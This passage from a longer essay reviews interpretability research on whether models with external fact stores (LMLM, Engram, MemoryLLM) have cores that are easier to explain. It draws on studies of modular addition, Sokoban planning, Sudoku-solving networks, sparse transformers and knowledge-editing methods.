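A better argument for the reply is that recalling facts may be the one thing a network does that has no illuminating explanation. This idea comes from *Fact Finding*, a series of online posts in which Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how an open model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced this recall, for 1,500 athletes, to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. The layers reliably turned a name into a sport, but the researchers could not say how.

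In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argued that the meaningful intermediate steps it had been looking for may not exist. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A task like this is pure memorisation, because no general property of the examples leads to the answer. An intermediate state in the network can then represent either an irrelevant general property, such as the athlete's first name being George, or an arbitrary mixture of individual cases, such as three parts LeBron James to one part Aaron Judge. Neither is a meaningful step towards the answer, so the only complete explanation is a list of every name with its sport.

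The argument does not apply to every kind of recall. The post describes a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb", in which general properties often give the right answer and the network has to memorise the exceptions. For example, adding "s" usually forms an English plural but fails for "child". The researchers thought that recalling an athlete's sport was close to pure memorisation, though the cultural origin of the athlete's name might give the network a hint.

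Researchers have since found more structure in how networks recognise an entity than in how they get from the entity to a fact. The entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found work across names and languages, which is a form of generalisation. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the only explanation for the step from Dallas to Texas is that Dallas is in Texas. This is what we would expect from the 2023 argument. The connection works like an entry in a lookup table, and the graph is informative because it shows how the network combines that entry with others.

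If the argument is right, a readable store both frees space in the core and provides the best available explanation of pure recall, which is a table, already written out in words. More of what remains in the core should then be computation with meaningful intermediate steps, which circuit tracing can sometimes find.

In the same posts, Nanda and colleagues recommended that analysts treat the early layers that look up facts as a closed box and study what later layers do with the result. If analysts can do this in an ordinary model, they already have some of the benefit of a store without one, which weakens the case for a store. But working out which part of the model to treat this way took a research team a good deal of work for one kind of fact, and Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that the part may differ when the same fact is asked for in other ways. LMLM's training separates lookup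 from the rest of the model in advance for every fact that the annotator marked.

Recall in current models also isn't always a single lookup. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that the same models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, even on simple questions about one fact, where there was nothing to work out. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model apparently used the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning. Real reasoning helped more, in large part because the model listed related facts that made the right one easier to recall.

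This makes it harder to separate recalling from reasoning, but it supports using an external store. In an ordinary model, some of what looks like reasoning may serve to recall a fact, and a reader has to guess which sentences do that. A core that can look the fact up needs fewer of those sentences.

The core would still look up many things in its own parameters. LMLM's entries cover facts about named entities, so irregular plurals, idioms, spelling, common knowledge and any residual facts stay in the core. It handles these largely through memorisation and rules of thumb, and according to the post, the memorised exceptions will be as hard to explain as any other fact.

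### How Engram's core uses the freed layers

The large-scale experiment with Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026, offers some evidence of what a network does when a memory takes over part of its work. Engram's tables are unreadable, but its developers compared a network that had them with a closely matched one that did not. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes the mechanism:

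1. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Apply a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number. Different phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight formulas and eight tables for each length.
3. Fetch the rows and join them into one list of numbers, e.
4. Compare e with the core's current activations, h, to calculate a gate between 0 and 1.
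5. Multiply the memory's contribution by the gate and add it to the activations.

With d for the number of dimensions, the gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here W<sub>K</sub> is a table of parameters that converts e into a form comparable with h, norm rescales both, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved numbers don't suit the context, the gate is close to 0 and they have little effect on the core.

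As *Let the Gate Decide* points out, the tokens alone determine which rows Engram fetches. An inspector would therefore learn nothing from a log of those rows that they couldn't learn from the text. Engram's core can only open or close the gate, unlike LMLM's core, which writes its own queries.

The developers started from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few run for each token. They cut the experts in each layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for memory tables. The original and modified models both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

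| Test | What it mainly requires | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science reasoning | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam knowledge | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA | general trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
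| PopQA | obscure entities | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

Reasoning scores rose more than knowledge scores on some pairs of tests, such as BBH and MMLU, but not on all of them, although the developers stress the larger gain in reasoning. Scores on C-Eval, a knowledge test, rose more than those on ARC-Challenge or MATH, which test reasoning. Surprisingly, a table of short phrases improved reasoning but barely helped with obscure entities.

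Their explanation is that the tables save the core some layers of processing. An ordinary network takes about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first two layers represent little more than the country Wales, the fourth represents a title for royal women, and only the sixth represents the particular person. With Engram, a lookup can supply much of this information in an early layer. The developers compared the two networks' activations layer by layer and found that layer 5 of the Engram network was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary one. When they decoded intermediate layers into predictions of the next token, the Engram network's predictions also approached its final output in earlier layers.

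This is good evidence that, contrary to premise 4, a memory can change how the rest of the network computes. However, Engram adds to the core's knowledge instead of replacing it. The comparison of layers used only the last tokens of named entities, so it mainly shows that the network finishes recognising names earlier. It doesn't show how the network reasons once it has recognised them.

The change may well be unwelcome to an analyst. The gains in reasoning suggest that training filled the freed layers with further computation, so there is probably more to explain in the same number of layers. An analyst might have fewer layers to trace in the Engram network when explaining something that both networks do, such as identifying Diana, but explaining everything the network does might take more work than before.

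The developers also switched the memory off after training. The network kept only 29% to 44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. So it relies heavily on the memory to recall facts, but mostly does not need it to answer questions about a supplied text. The developers did not report the same experiment for reasoning tests, because removing a part that the network had trained with could distort results on tasks that mix several abilities. The experiment therefore does not show how far reasoning depends on the memory.

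The gates are easier to read than the tables. In the published examples, they open at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The second phrase isn't a fact, so the tables evidently store common wording as well. According to a footnote, the model computes eight gates for each token, and not all of them follow a pattern people can interpret. The developers displayed the ones that best matched recognisable phrases.

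Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the rest of the design. *Lngram* (2026), which tests a related memory, also concludes that lookups let the main network form deeper representations earlier, and attributes most of the benefit to patterns of two or three tokens. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on two models called Logos and Praxis, reports the opposite. Both models had Engram-style tables, but training closed the gates almost completely. The average gate never exceeded 0.0141, and the developers released the models without the tables. They think the first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens well enough to make the lookups redundant. So a network may not use a memory attached to it, though in this case the near-zero gate values made that easy to discover.

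Builders may also have reasons to keep the core large. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained networks of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and let them retrieve passages from stores of different sizes. On multiple-choice tests, retrieval raised accuracy more for larger networks that had trained on more text. These were ordinary networks with RAG, so they had also memorised facts. If the pattern holds for cores trained with a store, the best systems will combine a large store with a large core, and the hoped-for small core may never be used.

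### A stricter separation and its cost

Apple researchers have built a network specifically to make the feed-forward layers interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, these layers receive a mixture of everything that earlier layers have computed, so it's hard to say what a given key responds to. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, feed them only the current token, without its context:

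$$X_{L+1} = X_L + \text{Attn}(X_L) + \text{FFN}_L(X_0)$$

Each feed-forward layer reads X<sub>0</sub>, the fixed list of numbers that represents a token at the start, instead of X<sub>L</sub>, the activations entering layer L, so only the attention layers use context. The model has 128,256 possible tokens, so each feed-forward layer has 128,256 possible outputs, which anyone can compute in advance.

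The resulting tables still contain numbers, but tokens with related meanings, such as personal names or places, draw on similar keys. Jaiswal and colleagues then halved the strength of the feed-forward layers in a model with about a billion parameters to see which abilities depend on those layers. The last column gives the score for random guessing.

| Test | Jaiswal and colleagues' category | Full strength | Half strength | Guessing |
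|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | recall | 36.1 | 10.9 | near 0 |
| ARC-Easy | recall | 51.6 | 31.7 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | reasoning | 37.2 | 33.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | reasoning | 70.2 | 68.0 | 50 |
| BoolQ | reasoning | 62.1 | 61.3 | 50 |
| Winogrande | reasoning | 52.3 | 50.1 | 50 |

They conclude that weakening the memory hurts recall more than reasoning. The scores are less convincing than they look, because the model was hardly better than guessing at Winogrande even with its memory intact, so that score could hardly fall. BoolQ has a similar problem, since always answering "yes" would score about 62%. A fairer measure is the share of the margin over guessing that was lost, which was about three-quarters for ARC-Easy, a third for HellaSwag and a tenth for PIQA, so a difference remains.

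The categories are also debatable. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which usually requires understanding the whole passage, and PIQA tests everyday knowledge about physical objects at least as much as inference. The experiment shows that the model depends on these layers much more for some tasks than for others, but those two groups of tasks may not correspond to facts and reasoning.

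Jaiswal and colleagues found that the strict separation made the model worse at predicting text, which they measured by perplexity (lower is better). After 50 billion training tokens, an ordinary network with 737 million parameters reached a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, while a MemoryLLM of the same size reached 22.1. Even a MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters reached only 20.9. However, MemoryLLM did better than an ordinary network of similar size when counting only the parameters that must be in fast memory while the model runs, which excludes the precomputed tables because they can be kept in cheaper storage.

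To close the gap, Jaiswal and colleagues built Flex-MemoryLLM, which lets part of the feed-forward parameters use the context again. The version that came close to an ordinary network's performance did this for three-eighths of them. Good performance thus seems to require some of the mixing that the design was meant to remove. LMLM had no comparable loss in language understanding, perhaps because it moves out particular facts and leaves the feed-forward layers as they are.

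### Arithmetic among the memorised facts

LMLM's builders chose to move statements that were facts about entities. Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead based the division on the network's own structure. They took three late layers of a model with 7 billion parameters and estimated the curvature of each component of the feed-forward weights, meaning how sharply the loss would rise, on average over a large sample of text, if that component changed slightly. Curvature is high for components used across many different texts and low for components that matter only for a few, because their effects hardly show up in the average. Removing the low-curvature components impaired both factual recall and arithmetic.

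The edited model could recite only 3% to 16% of the passages it had memorised word for word. It kept 95% to 106% of its score on tests of logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, and 74% to 86% on factual questions without one. Its score fell further on mathematics, where it kept 66% to 74%, than on factual questions.

In one problem, the damage appeared only in the final addition. The model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The original and edited versions wrote the same steps and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original then gave the correct total of 260, but the edited version gave 220.

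Merullo and colleagues can't say why. The model may have memorised sums much as it memorises facts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that would also score low on average curvature because few other tasks use it. Common facts, such as the largest city in a country, survived almost intact, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The method therefore seems to separate widely used parts of the network from rarely used ones, a division that only partly matches the one between reasoning and facts.

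If the model has memorised its sums, LMLM's recipe leaves much of the material that is hard to explain in the core, because no annotator marks 20 + 80 + 160 = 260 as a fact about an entity. Letting the core call a calculator would solve this particular problem. If the model instead has precise arithmetic machinery that it rarely uses, that machinery stays in the core, and circuit tracing could in principle explain it. Moving facts out would make the machinery easier to find only if it overlaps with the stored facts. The edit damaged both, but results from three layers of one model are weak evidence of overlap.

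### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have tested whether a core trained with a store is easier to interpret than a similar network trained without one. The work on Engram comes closest because it examines the insides of two well-matched networks, but it measures how early predictions form and which layers resemble each other, not how much effort it takes to explain the networks. Jaiswal and colleagues made the feed-forward layers easier to study, but did not test whether the attention layers, which are now the only layers that use context, became easier or harder to explain.

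Small-scale networks for such a comparison already exist, because Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary counterpart for each of their four cores. Training each of the larger cores took no more computing than a single H100, an Nvidia AI processor, can do in eight days, so training cost is not much of an obstacle.

An experimenter would have to choose a task that both networks do equally well without stored facts, such as answering a question from a supplied passage. The experimenter could then trace the circuits in both networks and compare how many components are needed to reproduce the behaviour to a given accuracy, or how often the circuit correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. To address the problem of shrinking, the experimenter could add a third network, an LMLM core cut down until it only matches the ordinary network's test scores. If this smaller core were still easier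 to explain, the benefit would not depend on leaving the freed capacity unused.

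## What small networks with little factual knowledge have shown

No one has run that comparison yet, so the nearest substitute for a core without facts is a small network that never had any. Researchers have trained such networks on arithmetic and puzzles, then tried to work out how they get their answers. If ordinary models are hard to analyse mainly because they store facts, these networks should be easy to analyse.

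### Addition on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers. The network's dimensions imply that it had about 227,000 parameters. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After much longer training it answered nearly all the others correctly, so it must have learned a general method.

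The method places the numbers on a circle. With P numbers in all, the network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/P and k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs using formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

These give the position of the sum on the circle. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

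An example is 10 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock, with k = 1. Ten o'clock is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Three o'clock is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. For the sum, the formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which correspond to 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

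With 113 numbers, a single circle would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the number one above it would total about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

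### A rival algorithm, and a dispute

Similar networks may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a clock with 59 numbers. They found that some used the method above, which they called the Clock, and others used one they called the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers to get a point inside the circle, then doubles that point's angle. For 10 + 3 on the twelve-hour clock, the average lies at 15°, and doubling gives 30°, or one o'clock again.

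This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, because each circle places different pairs opposite each other.

Both kinds of network answer correctly, so their answers don't show which method they use, much as with the two Halden Tools cores. Their scores do, because in the Pizza the right answer gets a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. Small changes in a network's design determined which method it learned, and some networks learned neither.

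Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier work had described what enters and leaves the feed-forward layer but not how the layer turns one into the other. This was almost two years after Nanda and colleagues had announced that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the Pizza networks contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and that area is the score the network needs. They used this description to calculate limits on the layer's error from its parameters, without running the network on every question.

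A year later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed the distinction between the two methods. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and found that the supposed Clock network also adds the positions of the two numbers, as a Pizza does. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. All these accounts put the numbers on circles and disagree only about the later steps. It took several research groups nearly three years to get this far with a one-layer network that does a single sum.

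### A network that plans its moves

Sokoban is a better test of reasoning. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Since boxes can't be pulled, one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by trial and error. It received rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step, but nobody gave it a planning method. The network is recurrent, meaning it passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, here three times before each move.

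The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict future moves from the network's activations. The probes were over 90% accurate at predicting where boxes would go up to 50 steps later. The network evidently had a plan, but the researchers found no mechanism for comparing alternative plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network had none.

In 2025 many of the same researchers published a fuller account. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan is visible without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations that matches the board. In a channel for moving boxes right, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will later go right. The network builds its plan as follows:

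1. It marks a few possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

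The last step is the kind of competition between plans that the earlier study had failed to find.

To test the account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the box-movement channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of trials. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4.

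The researchers describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in only 53.2% of trials. Some of the strategy is also implicit, as it was in MYCIN. The path channels don't represent a path's length, but the network usually chooses the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. The researchers confirmed this by making the agent take the longer of two routes.

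This is the most encouraging case for builders of external stores, because the explanation covers a whole procedure and lets people alter it. But the network was unusually easy to inspect. Unlike a language core, it works on a board, and its channels line up with that board, so a researcher can overlay a plan on the level and look at it.

### Solving Sudoku without showing the steps

Two designs from 2025 come closer to the idea of a small, powerful core. The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, and the tiny recursive model (TRM) has about 7 million. Each takes in a puzzle, revises a set of activations many times without producing any intermediate text, and returns the completed grid.

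HRM has a fast module that updates several times for each update of a slow one. TRM replaces both with a single two-layer network f. As *Resample the Answer* (2026) describes it, the network keeps a current answer y and a working state z, and updates them from the puzzle x:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{six times, then} \quad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{once}$$

The network has few parameters, but its computation is long. It goes through this cycle three times in each of 16 steps, so the same two layers run 336 times on one puzzle.

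TRM's results are impressive for its size. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that it scored about 86% on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it also solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a solver can infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, but only 8% of that test's harder successor.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM arrives at its answers. HRM solved 55% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles but sometimes failed a puzzle with only one blank cell. On very easy puzzles, it often found the solution and then spoiled it by continuing to revise. On hard ones, the error typically stayed about the same for many steps and then suddenly fell to zero. In other runs, the network got stuck on a wrong answer.

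Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing, with each step another attempt to reach a solution. Based on this description, they added easier puzzles to the training set and gave the model many varied attempts at each test puzzle, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) found that many of TRM's errors also come from runs that get stuck, and added random noise to free them. With this change, TRM solved 98.75% of the puzzles, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

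So researchers learned to predict some of the failures and prevent many of them, but "guessing" doesn't explain how the network produces such good guesses. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for the mechanism. Their probes detected from HRM's activations, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell broke one of the rules of Sudoku. But erasing the directions the probes had found changed performance no more than erasing random directions, so the experiment gave no evidence that the network uses this information to correct itself.

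Rodrigues and Kang then trained a second network to separate the activations into features, a method related to the one behind circuit tracing. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.63 percentage points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40, a difference that could easily be chance. In a version of HRM trained by another method, both removals lowered the share by about 29.6 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the activations instead of depending on a few important features, but acknowledge that a different way of finding or ranking features might do better.

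Their summary of HRM as gradually refining a solution seems to contradict Ren and Liu, but the evidence that this happens on any one puzzle is weak. The curves behind the summary are averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu had already shown that the average error falls smoothly even though single puzzles show sudden jumps.

HRM's division into a slow and a fast module also did little to explain how it solved problems. The developing solution was mainly in the slow module for Sudoku, but the fast module held the intermediate path for mazes. A recurrent transformer without the two modules slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku.

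A different Sudoku network was much easier to interpret. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions written out step by step. The transformer organised its information by rows, columns and boxes. In its last feed-forward layer, they found neurons that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit and promote that digit. This is the easiest kind of move in Sudoku, so the comparison with HRM isn't quite fair. But writing out the steps probably made the network easier to interpret, because it has to find only one move at a time.

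### Why size is a poor guide

Much smaller networks can also be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In one family, the task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC's *AlgZoo* sets a demanding standard for explaining these networks. A good explanation should let someone estimate from the parameters how often the network is right, at least as efficiently as by testing it on random lists. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, ARC's researchers correctly calculated that it would be wrong about once in 13,000 lists. They more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they have not fully explained one with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

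The researchers partly worked out how the trained network's 16 neurons operate. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others track the largest number with some other item left out. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand, with 22 neurons, which they understand and which is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, and most of the remaining 11 have too many connections to separate.

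| Parameters | Task | How far the explanation goes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | second-largest of three numbers | more or less complete |
| 432 | second-largest of ten numbers | 5 of 16 neurons |
| about 227,000 | modular addition | nearly complete, with some steps disputed |
| 1.29 million | Sokoban | main planning steps, 75 of 96 channels |
| 27 million (HRM) | Sudoku and mazes | where the solution is, but not how the network finds it |

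These entries use different standards, and ARC's is stricter than the Sokoban study's. The Sokoban network would surely count as unexplained by ARC's standard. The Sokoban study would count ARC's 432-parameter network as partly explained. Even so, parameter count is clearly a poor guide to how much of a network people can understand. The structure of the task and of the network seems to matter more.

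In 2019 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on circuits, that related interpretability to capability instead of size. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat better ones to be harder, because their concepts would be confused. Stronger models would be easier to understand again as they learned concepts like those people use, but models well beyond human ability would become harder because they would develop concepts that people lack. If he is right, making a core weaker could make it harder to understand. The conjecture was an informed guess, and the networks in the table do such different things that comparing them can't test it.

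### Fewer connections instead of fewer parameters

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the capability and readability of language models together. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can interact with only a few others, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

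Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without making it fail, then counted the remaining connections. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the text. A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Their prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Each circuit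 they explained in detail took roughly a day of a researcher's work, and they had deliberately chosen tasks that looked simple.

The most relevant result concerns model size. For a model of a given total size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. When the researchers made the model larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits shrank and prediction improved, so at a given level of capability, a larger sparse model had smaller circuits than a smaller one. This fits what the Welch bound implies about shrinking a network, and it counts against the idea that builders should shrink the core once the facts have been removed. A large core with few connections may well be easier to read than a small, dense one.

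However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to compete with the best ones. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems. In more complex tasks, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also did other things.

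*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a later model by Drori that is sparse except for a dense output stage and loses less capability than a fully sparse one. An external store might also reduce the loss, because a network that doesn't have to hold particular facts could perhaps manage with fewer connections. Apparently nobody has tried combining an external store with a sparse network.

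### From puzzles to language

Facts may be one obstacle to understanding a network, but they aren't the only one. ARC's 432-parameter network holds no facts about the world, and its makers still can't fully explain it. It is a counterexample to the simplest version of the builders' reply, that a core will be readable once it is small and holds few facts. HRM, a larger network, provides similar evidence.

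These failures carry over to language better than the successes do. A network that only compares ten numbers is hard to explain, so a core that reads and writes English is probably at least as hard to explain, even with its facts stored elsewhere. The successes depended on conditions that a language core lacks. Nanda and colleagues could run every possible question, and the mathematics they needed already existed. The Sokoban researchers knew what a plan should look like and where on the board to find it. LMLM's largest core has about 300 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, has to handle any text, and still contains grammar, word meanings and common knowledge. Gao and colleagues did explain circuits in language models, but only for narrow choices between two continuations, in models trained on code.

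None of these cases directly tests the strong claim. The puzzle networks, like MYCIN's interpreter, never held the facts, and sparse training changes the connections without moving any facts out. Moving facts out could still make a core easier to understand, even if it remained hard to understand. The evidence favours a more modest version of the reply, in which builders also train the core for readability and accept the drawbacks.

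HRM was hard to read partly because it did all its work in activations, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow's network wrote out one move at a time. LMLM's design may help with this difficulty. Its lookups would similarly divide a long chain of reasoning into shorter pieces for an analyst to read, but only where the next step needs a fact from the store.

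## What can be learned about the core by editing the store

The second reply to the strong claim is that an editable store removes some of the need to look inside the core to understand it, because anyone who can edit the store can run experiments on the core. They can change a fact, ask the same question again, and see whether the answer changes.

Let f(x, M) be the system's answer to question x when the store contains M. The function f covers everything else, meaning the core and the search program. If P(a | x, M) is the probability that the system gives answer a, the effect of a record r on that answer is

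$$E(r) = P(a \mid x, M) - P(a \mid x, M')$$

where M′ is the store after the experimenter removes or alters r. The effect is 0 if the edit makes no difference, and 1 if it turns a certain answer into one the system never gives.

This is enough to distinguish the two cores that made the same lookups about Halden Tools. If the experimenter changes the country of Graz from Austria to Norway, the chaining core answers "Norway", so the record has an effect of 1 on the answer "Austria". The habit core still answers "Austria", so the effect is 0. Changing the city of Brandt Optics from Graz to Lisbon would make their queries differ too. The chaining core would look up the country of Lisbon, while the habit core would still look up the country of Graz.

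As in activation patching, the experimenter changes one thing and compares the results. But editing the store changes a line of text, so the experimenter knows what the change means and doesn't need access to the core's activations.

Altering a record is usually a cleaner test than deleting it. After a deletion, LMLM's search may return a different entry or the word "unknown", and that unusual result might itself change the answer. An altered record returns the kind of value the core usually receives, such as "Norway".

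### Why the same test is harder on parameters

If an ordinary model holds the three facts in its parameters, the experimenter has to change what it has stored about Graz without changing anything else. Several methods attempt this. ROME changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, MEMIT changes those of a few neighbouring layers, and AlphaEdit tries to restrict its changes to directions that don't affect existing knowledge.

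*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods with SCR, which leaves the parameters unchanged and supplies the new fact as text. The table gives their scores for single edits to a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Edited fact | Questions that follow from it | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
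| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 |

One ROME edit removed most of the model's ability to answer unrelated questions. The damage also accumulates with repeated edits, and after 100 ROME edits the model's accuracy in mathematical reasoning was close to zero, although AlphaEdit left it almost unchanged. An experimenter can avoid the accumulation by starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model, so the single-edit scores matter more here.

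Ren and colleagues' explanation is geometric. A network's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If s<sub>k</sub> is the typical size of the activations along direction k, and an edit shifts them by c<sub>k</sub>, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

A small shift can therefore be very large relative to the typical size for that direction. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest typical size was about 128 million times the smallest. Large relative changes went with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry any meaning. Their theory plausibly explains some methods' side effects, but it doesn't prove that every parameter edit must have them.

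*Moir* (2026) points out that the usual check for side effects can't detect damage to other abilities, because its test questions come from the same collection as the edits.

Even after a successful edit, a model may not hold the new fact the way it holds its other facts. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers concentrate on it. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the average probability of the right answer was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for facts edited with ROME. They then searched for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many edits. Removing the set they found, 10% of the edited layer's weights, made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of ROME edits not used in the search.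 An experiment on a model edited this way therefore tests how it handles an unusually strong new fact while the old one is still present.

The edit may also fail to reach the reasoning the experimenter wants to test. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of updating models, mainly on cancer treatments. In an additional test on facts from Wikidata, MEMIT raised accuracy on the edited facts by 38.1 percentage points, but accuracy on questions that combined them with other facts did not improve. If an ordinary model still answered "Austria" after such an edit, nobody could tell whether it was reciting the answer or the new fact had not reached its chain of reasoning.

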